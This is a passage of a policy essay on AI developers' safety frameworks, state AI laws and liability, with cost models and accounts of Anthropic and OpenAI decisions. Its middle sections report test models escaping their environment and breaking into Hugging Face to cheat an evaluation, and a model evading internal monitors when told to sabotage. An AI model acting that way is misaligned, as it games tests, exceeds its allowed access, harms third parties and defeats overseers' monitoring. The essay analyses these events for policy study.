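Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators added a provision stating that the law creates no private right of action. The Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits and the protection of confidential information to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency. It does not identify who asked for the provision on private lawsuits. That provision is also much weaker than the shield in SB 3444, because it gives victims no new claim but leaves their existing claims under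 ordinary injury law intact.

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, arguing that audits were premature because AI safety had no certified auditors or settled standards. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Auditors are scarce, and Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for them now. But the law gives everyone about eighteen months to prepare, and auditors have to judge only whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

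That limit makes audits easier for developers to accept, since they still write the standard. Even so, SB 315 was apparently the first state bill with mandatory audits that OpenAI had endorsed. The divide between voluntary and binding rules described the company's positions fairly well in 2024, but it no longer does now that OpenAI has supported this bill.

### The break-in that California's law did not cover

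In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

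Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI disclosed the incident even though SB 53 did not require it to. The law generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident in September 2025, as part of changes meant to satisfy opponents. SB 3261 would also have covered a loss of control that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.

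On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. These would be binding duties that go beyond publishing a policy. OpenAI did not propose letting companies like Hugging Face sue under the law.

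One possible motive is competition. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs while early-stage teams often could not. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the new costs would keep out few start-ups unless California also lowered that threshold. OpenAI had just suffered the failure it was asking the state to regulate, and had already paid for much of the monitoring. It would therefore have less to lose from the request than a rival in neither position, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

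In September the company endorsed four California bills, according to Nair (2026). They dealt with independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, biological threats, and chatbots and children. The bill on chatbots and children lets families sue.

### Where each line fails

The distinction between official enforcement and private damages fits the records of OpenAI and Anthropic better than the other two distinctions do, at least for catastrophic-risk laws that passed. It does not fit the trade groups, several of which opposed SB 53 and SB 315 even though neither law let victims sue. The distinction between voluntary and binding rules fits their record better, so treating the trade groups' positions as the developers' own would hide this difference.

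The evidence that the companies draw the line at private damages is also weaker than the number of bills suggests. No legislature came close to passing a catastrophic-risk law that gave victims a new right to damages, so neither company had to accept or reject one that was likely to pass. Disclosure laws can also affect private claims. Transformer points out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what reasonable care requires, so a developer that accepts a disclosure law gives future claimants some evidence to use against it.

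The table names the developers whose positions each line fails to predict. It leaves out trade groups.

| Bill | Distant or present harm | Voluntary or binding rules | Official enforcement or private damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Anthropic leaned in favour; Musk backed it | Unclear: only the attorney general could seek damages |
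| SB 53 (California, 2025) | OpenAI sought other ways to comply | Anthropic supported it | OpenAI sought other ways to comply |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None for the final law | OpenAI cites its work on the law | None for the final law |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026, not passed) | OpenAI backed a shield for catastrophes until May | Anthropic opposed it, though it imposed almost no duties | Anthropic opposed a shield against damages |
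| SB 3261 (Illinois, 2026, not passed) | Anthropic backed rules on harm to children | Anthropic supported it | Anthropic backed liability for harm to children |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | None | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | None |

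## Sincere belief in catastrophic risk as an explanation

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks before state legislators took up bills on catastrophic risk, so the companies' positions on those bills are weak evidence of why they wrote the frameworks. If sincere belief is the reason, founders and senior staff thought AI could kill millions and put most of their effort into preventing that, and less into harms they considered smaller or that courts and civil rights agencies already handled.

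Anyone can claim to fear a catastrophe, so the claim alone is weak evidence of sincerity. A founder who voiced the fear before having anything to sell had less reason to invent it. Private messages are better evidence than speeches, at least if the writer did not expect outsiders to read them. Actions that lose a company money or control are the strongest evidence. The explanation would be weaker if executives had dismissed the danger in private, or if companies had dropped their protective arrangements once these made it harder to raise money.

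### What founders said before they had products

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview quoted in NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up human-level AI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found the idea "completely bonkers". Such talk was unlikely to make a start-up look respectable. Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

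Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Elon Musk by email that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In November he proposed bylaws requiring OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The proposal resembles the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published eight years later.

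Although these emails were private, Altman might have exaggerated his worry because he was courting a donor who already feared AI. A message from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, is harder to discount. In January 2016 Musk forwarded him a warning that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". His private view of openness was more calculating than OpenAI's public one, but he took the danger seriously.

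Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning, at Google in 2016. The paper named privacy and fairness as related problems worth studying but left them to other researchers. This is some evidence for the second half of the explanation, that safety researchers separated the two kinds of harm before either was a legal threat to them.

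On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who did not run AI companies. Anthropic published the first framework less than four months later.

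The statement is weaker evidence than the earlier writings. By May 2023 the signers' companies were selling chatbots or offering them to the public, and signing did not commit anyone to anything. But it shows that the leaders of the first three companies to publish frameworks had all publicly endorsed the fear beforehand. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called such fears far-fetched in 2016, and Meta published a framework only after promising governments that it would. Its leader's beliefs are therefore a poor explanation for Meta's framework.

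### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise. But the lawsuit made public many emails, texts and private notes.

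Some correspondence between OpenAI's founders supports the explanation of sincere belief. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company in which Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most work. They said OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Brockman and Sutskever had risked their main source of money over a danger most people would then have thought fanciful.

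Brockman's own notes from that month show that he was also thinking about money. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes one in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He therefore had two reasons to resist Musk, his fear of a dictatorship and his hope of a fortune. At trial Brockman acknowledged that his stake might be worth close to $30 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

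In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. Local News Matters reports that Musk's lawyer used the journal to argue that Brockman knew the plan would break assurances to Musk. These notes are relevant to whether he was honest with a donor, but they don't show that he doubted the danger of AI, since a person can deceive a business partner while believing that AI may end the world.

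In their letter to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not raised the question of control sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. People in their position rarely describe how money distorted their own judgement about safety.

Musk's private words also match his public ones. He texted Altman in February 2023 that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). But Musk had wanted most of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI, and he later founded xAI, which also seeks a profit. His fear may be real, but it has not stopped him from doing what he says makes AI unsafe.

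The testimony most damaging to OpenAI on safety came from Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not think he was telling the truth. If she is right, a chief executive who had warned of extinction was willing to evade a modest precaution when it was inconvenient. This is one witness's account, and the verdict did not depend on it.

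Most of the founders' emails date from 2015 to 2019, years before anyone published a framework. Although they are good evidence of what the founders feared when they started, they reveal little about what executives were thinking in 2023. They also hardly mention discrimination, copyright or injured users. That may reflect the founders' priorities, but it may also be because lawyers selected the emails for a dispute about corporate structure, to which such harms had little relevance.

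### What became of the structures

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each adopted a structure meant to protect a mission from commercial pressure. If these structures really limited the founders' profits, adopting them was what economists call a costly signal of belief in catastrophic risk, because founders without that belief would want to keep the profits.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The cap was generous, but it would have limited investors' returns if AI became as valuable as the founders expected.

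The arrangement failed when it was seriously tested. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent.

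The foundation also kept substantial formal powers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a special share gives it control of nearly all appointments to the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the articles of incorporation do not define. When making those decisions, directors may consider only the mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that this rule was among twenty concessions the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before allowing the restructuring. State officials therefore deserve some of the credit for what remains of the original design.

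DeepMind's protections were weaker. In 2021, Google ended talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence, and two years later it merged DeepMind with another of its research groups. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the following year.

Anthropic has so far kept the most. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can elect a majority of its seven directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this public purpose could lead some investors to discount the stock, which would be a measurable cost. Anthropic has also been preparing to give Amodei and other founders shares with extra votes, which could protect the mission from outside shareholders or simply protect the founders. The trust has not yet had to publicly overrule management on a decision worth billions, so nobody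 knows whether it would.

### Whether founders' beliefs still matter

This history supports the objection that the founders' sincerity hardly matters. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and investors can supply. They expect a return and can move their money to a rival. A company that holds back a profitable model for the public good will therefore lose funding and fall behind the frontier. The companies that remain at the frontier will behave like profit-maximizers whatever their founders believe.

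The founders anticipated the problem. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working for Musk at Tesla, warned in January 2018 that investors in a for-profit OpenAI might push it "in the wrong directions". Musk wrote in December 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, concludes from the testimony that costs clearly constrained OpenAI's choices, though how far profit itself motivated the change is still disputed.

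However, competition for capital can only remove behaviour that investors notice and dislike. Many precautions also make a product more reliable, and investors have little reason to punish a policy that has not yet delayed much revenue. They may also tolerate a founder's scruples if they cannot easily find the same talent elsewhere, as Anthropic's fundraising suggests. The argument therefore explains why the caps on profit disappeared better than it explains why anyone wrote a framework. It does imply that a framework will last only while it costs the developer little, but OpenAI's two-week halt to some training in 2026 was too short to show whether this is true.

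Self-interest can also shape what people sincerely believe. Altman reasoned in 2015 that AI was dangerous, that nobody could stop it, and that his own group should therefore build it before Google did. Musk likewise thought a victory for DeepMind would be terrible and that he should control the alternative. Their reasoning is suspect because both were ambitious and both concluded that the safest course was to put themselves in charge.

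But the suspicion applies mainly to the last step of the reasoning, the claim that a developer must stay at the frontier to prevent a catastrophe. The claim that AI could be catastrophic deserves more credence. Legg and Altman expressed their fears before they had products, and Hinton and Bengio reached similar conclusions without companies to promote. Manufacturers accused of selling something dangerous also usually deny it.

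The third objection is the strongest. Belief in catastrophic risk may explain why a company wrote a framework, but it does not explain why the company fights a bereaved family in court. A company that thinks a harm is comparatively small could compensate the people harmed. The belief also does not explain why OpenAI at first backed the Illinois liability shield, which covered the same harms that its framework addresses.

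Someone who sincerely believes in catastrophic risk might still contest liability for present harms for two reasons. She may think the claims are legally wrong, as some independent scholars do about copyright. Or she may think the world is safer if her company stays ahead of less careful rivals, so that a ruinous judgment would make catastrophe more likely. The second reason fits copyright, where damages could in theory exceed a developer's entire value. It is much less convincing for a single family's claim, although one precedent can affect many later cases. It is also too broad, because it would excuse a company from almost any obligation that cost money.

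### How belief and interest could be told apart

Sincere fear and commercial interest can both start from the premise that AI will soon do most human work. If so, it may be extremely dangerous and will certainly be worth a fortune. The people most willing to spend years on AI when it looked hopeless were those who believed this, so it is unsurprising that many ended up both frightened and rich. On the day in June 2026 that OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock market listing became public, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier AI down if necessary (Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent*). Their call could have been sincere even if they also welcomed the timing.

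A company could adopt a low-cost framework or fight a billion-dollar claim under either motive, so such actions cannot show which one is driving it. The informative cases are those in which the motives conflict. A company that acts on belief should support liability for catastrophes even when it might have to pay, or at least propose an equally demanding rule instead. It should also concede inexpensive, well-founded claims over present harms, because winning them does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If it contests those claims as hard as the expensive ones, the reason is probably not its executives' view of which harms matter most.

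The stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may test whether founders' beliefs sustain the frameworks. New shareholders will want returns, and Anthropic's founders may have enough votes to resist them. If founders' beliefs do sustain the frameworks, a company whose founders keep control should keep expensive commitments longer than one whose founders do not. If competition for capital determines whether commitments last, both companies should weaken theirs once they start to cost serious money.

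Litigation could supply the evidence that the Musk case lacked. Board minutes and drafts from 2023 would show whether executives were arguing about pandemics or Congress before they adopted their frameworks. They might also show whether anyone proposed including discrimination or harm to users, and what reason the others gave for leaving it out.

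## The low cost of distant commitments as an explanation

On this explanation, developers volunteered catastrophic-risk frameworks and contested liability for present harms mainly because the frameworks cost less. A developer does not have to fear catastrophe very much to promise safeguards against it if the promise costs little. When Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, it considered its own models too weak to trigger the expensive safeguards, so the commitment did not require it to delay a product. Authors and newspapers, and later bereaved families, wanted money for things that had already happened.

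Low cost alone doesn't explain why developers published frameworks, since companies leave many cheap things undone. But it can explain why a weak reason, such as a little good publicity, was enough. If this explanation is right, developers will revise, reinterpret or drop their commitments as models approach a threshold and the commitments become expensive to keep.

### What a promise costs

A developer pays one part of a framework's cost every year and the other part only if a model becomes dangerous. The expected cost today, C, is roughly:

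C = R + (p × k × D) ÷ (1 + r)^t

R is the running cost of tests, staff and reports, p is the chance that a model crosses the threshold, and k is the chance that the developer then keeps its promise instead of revising it. D is what the delay and the extra safeguards would cost. The developer discounts D at a yearly rate r because it would not fall due for t years.

The expected cost of a lawsuit has a similar form, with lawyers' fees in place of R and the chance of losing in place of p. It has no k because a defendant can appeal or settle but cannot revise a judgment against it. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the discount rate is 15 percent.

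| Invented example | Framework, threshold four years away | Framework, threshold three months away | Lawsuit, two years from judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain cost | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Chance of crossing the threshold, or of losing | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of keeping the promise | 40% | 40% | Does not apply |
| Cost of delay, or damages | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
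| Expected cost today | $134 million | $368 million | $731 million |

The damages figure is realistic, since Anthropic settled one set of piracy claims for half that amount. Four years ahead, the framework costs less than a fifth as much as the lawsuit, even though the developer thinks there is an even chance that a model will cross the threshold.

With the threshold three months away, the result depends mostly on k, the probability that the developer keeps its promise. A developer that is 90 percent likely to keep it faces an expected cost of $802 million, more than the lawsuit would cost. One that is 10 percent likely to keep it faces $107 million, less than the framework's expected cost when the threshold was distant. A framework can therefore stay cheap as the threshold approaches only if the developer is willing to abandon it.

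The model leaves out the consequences of revising a promise, which may include public criticism and resignations. It also counts the delay only as a loss, although a safeguard that stops an AI model from attacking other people's computers also improves the product.

### Harms larger than the company

A developer liable for a catastrophe would also pay less than the harm it caused if that harm exceeded the company's worth. Claimants can recover no more than the company is worth, so it is judgment-proof for the rest. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

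Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer's expected payment is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $5 billion and halves the risk would cut the expected harm by $10 billion but the developer's expected payment by only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its liability would not take it.

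The developer's spending also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it causes even if it took care. Halving the risk would reduce its expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, so it would not spend even $800 million to do so. Under negligence, it pays nothing if it took reasonable care. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, spending $800 million would remove the whole expected payment of $1 billion and be worth it. Courts' view of reasonable care could therefore affect how much a developer spends on reducing the risk even of harms it could never fully pay for.

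Congress deliberately created a similar gap for nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment, but a reactor accident can do more damage than the cap covers.

A developer cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so it risks less than it seems to by accepting liability for the largest harms. This judgment-proof problem supports the low-cost explanation only in part, because it also means that the law gives a selfish developer too little reason to prevent those harms. When a developer does spend heavily on prevention, fear of damages is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. The problem also does not arise for most present harms, since a developer can pay one family's damages in full.

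### The ways out of a framework

If developers wanted cheap promises, they would write texts that kept k low. Most frameworks do contain ways out, some of them explicit.

OpenAI says that if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are real, but the last one lets the least careful developer set the minimum level of safeguards.

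Anthropic's exception widened over time. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has an appendix on its commitments related to competitors.

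Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's thresholds also take other developers into account. The most serious level applies when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matches a rival's might not reach it.

Such clauses do not prove bad faith, because a sincere developer would want an exception for cases where a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons. Withholding a similar model would then protect few people and cost the developer a great deal. But a developer under commercial pressure would want the same exception and would also decide whether it applied.

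Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks promise. They graded each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and for each of the 780 scores they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

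They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which is hard to explain by expense alone. Appointing a senior risk officer or letting internal auditors check compliance costs very little compared with training a model. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies have avoided promising these measures, which would limit management's discretion by giving somebody inside the company standing to object when management wanted to proceed.

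Vague thresholds also give developers discretion. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. A developer with a vague threshold can avoid acting without revising its promise, because it can decide that the threshold has not been met.

The scores are limited evidence of motive. They measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Scoring also involves subjective judgment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They scored the frameworks before Anthropic's largest revision.

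### Anthropic as its thresholds came near

Anthropic first faced a threshold with expensive safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It released the model on 22 May with stronger safeguards as a precaution, though it had not established that they were required. It added filters that checked conversations for weapons-related content in real time and tightened protection against theft of the model's weights.

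Anthropic kept its promise in this case, but it had just made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard. It dates that revision to 14 May, eight days before the release. The company no longer had to protect the weights against insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that processed them. Such protection is expensive because it slows down the company's own engineers. The product also wasn't visibly delayed, so the episode tested Anthropic's willingness to pay for safeguards more than its willingness to wait.

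Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that it abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every frontier developer, so a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. In the policy's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. The second was a perverse incentive. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could be forced to pause or to buy very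 costly safeguards, so it had a reason not to declare the threshold crossed.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, attributed it to more than changed circumstances. By Mowshowitz's account, he thinks making specific commitments was itself a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, but he had argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment.

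The argument about perverse incentives is persuasive, but making it comes close to admitting that the low-cost explanation is partly right. It implies that the old policy was tolerable while the thresholds were distant and began to distort the company's judgment once they were near. The collective action argument explains the timing less well, because Anthropic had well-funded rivals in 2023 too. The best defence of it is that in 2023 Anthropic could hope that other developers or governments would adopt equally strict rules, and by 2026 it knew they had not.

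The new version still has a cost, because Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports, with external review, and a roadmap for its safety work. In the model's terms, it accepted a higher running cost, R, and made the large conditional cost less likely. A company does this if it wants to keep a safety programme but doesn't want a document written years earlier to stop the company.

Anthropic has since held back valuable models anyway. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to general customers, with added safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks,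 so the framework probably did not require this delay.

The same seems to be true of the delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

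That estimate measures the effect on the world, and the delay could hurt Anthropic more. A company that starts its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Still, Anthropic can use its computers for other work in the meantime, and it chose when to delay and for how long. These restraints count against the idea that Anthropic holds back only when it has little to lose. But they do not show that its framework binds it, because in both cases the company seems to have acted on its own judgment and not because a model had crossed a threshold.

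### What OpenAI did when Astra reached "Critical"

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's framework was stricter than Anthropic's. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical cyber level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out what these would be.

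On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. The table compares the main provisions of OpenAI's framework with what the company did over the next four weeks.

| Provision | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|
| Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security requirements; continued the rest |
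| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Encrypted copies of the model, isolated its test environments and monitored all its use of tools |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Still rewriting on 18 August; rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the old text |
| Judge the safeguards sufficient before release | Leadership approved them, and release began on 3 September |

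Whether OpenAI complied with the first provision depends on how one reads it. Read plainly, it calls for all development to stop, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes only a partial pause. But on 7 August the company had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The provision also requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, and the company announced new controls on the same day as the possible rating, so on this reading the duty to halt ended almost immediately. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general Critical standard that an outsider could use to check the controls.

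OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its two-week pause in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as part of its response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the possible Critical rating. Two weeks later, OpenAI linked the pause to the break-in alone. If the later account is right, the framework's main effect was the hold on some Astra work after 7 August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it confirmed the rating.

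Even so, the framework had become expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model increased the computing used by roughly 20 percent, though the figure varied widely. If staff can't show within thirty minutes that an alert at the highest level is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers whenever Astra uses tools.

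OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra gradually. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

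OpenAI also could have cited an outside test to justify a rating below Critical. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 problems in real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but it did not break into any fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI relied instead on its own tests, in which Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A company that cared only about making its promise easy to keep would probably have relied on Irregular's results.

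The decision to release is harder to assess. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The company also found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor without such instructions, and judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole. Outsiders saw only a summary of the safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

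That August, Anthropic said instead that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which had the stricter written commitments, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had relaxed its own, did not. One would expect this if written commitments mattered, but the comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two companies, with different models and different incidents.

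In late September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It is unclear whether the framework required this. By late November researchers were using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI gave up one version of a product but kept its place at the frontier.

### Whether a framework can be used in court

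Another objection to the low-cost explanation is that publishing a framework may immediately expose a developer to lawsuits. A developer that has described a danger and named a precaution against it has given claimants part of a negligence case. It can hardly argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way. Their main precedent is a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. Like most tugs at the time, they had no working radio receivers, which could have warned them. The court still found the owner at fault, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that its competitors lacked it too. And if several competitors had promised the safeguard in their frameworks, a claimant could use those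 promises to show that it was feasible.

But a framework can also help the defendant. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce a company's exposure. A developer that followed a respectable framework has evidence that it took care. American courts also tend to treat a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of negligence rather than proof, partly because a stricter approach would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards.

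So the legal risk comes mostly from breaking a framework, and publishing one may even be an advantage. This gives developers a reason to promise only what they will certainly do, word the rest loosely, and revise a commitment before they would have to break it. Legal exposure may therefore weaken frameworks, even though it raises their cost.

Two features of the frameworks reduce the exposure further. First, they mostly leave out present harms, so the family of an injured chatbot user will find little in them about the injury. The risk assessments that Adam's Law requires should be much more useful to such a family. Second, OpenAI designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the one that counts under California's SB 53. The fines for breaking a framework should therefore apply to that text and not to the Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt.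 SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that ban also covers statements in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 also makes large developers publish and justify any material change to the framework that counts, which makes quiet revision harder.

### How much of the cheapness claim survives

The claim that frameworks demanded little of developers when they adopted them is well supported. No developer had to delay a model to publish one, and the texts left room for revision. The claim is most plausible for companies that published because they had promised to at Seoul and that committed themselves to less, such as Amazon and xAI, which did not include conditions for halting development. The only documented delays are at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the claim that the commitments still demand little is largely untested for the other developers.

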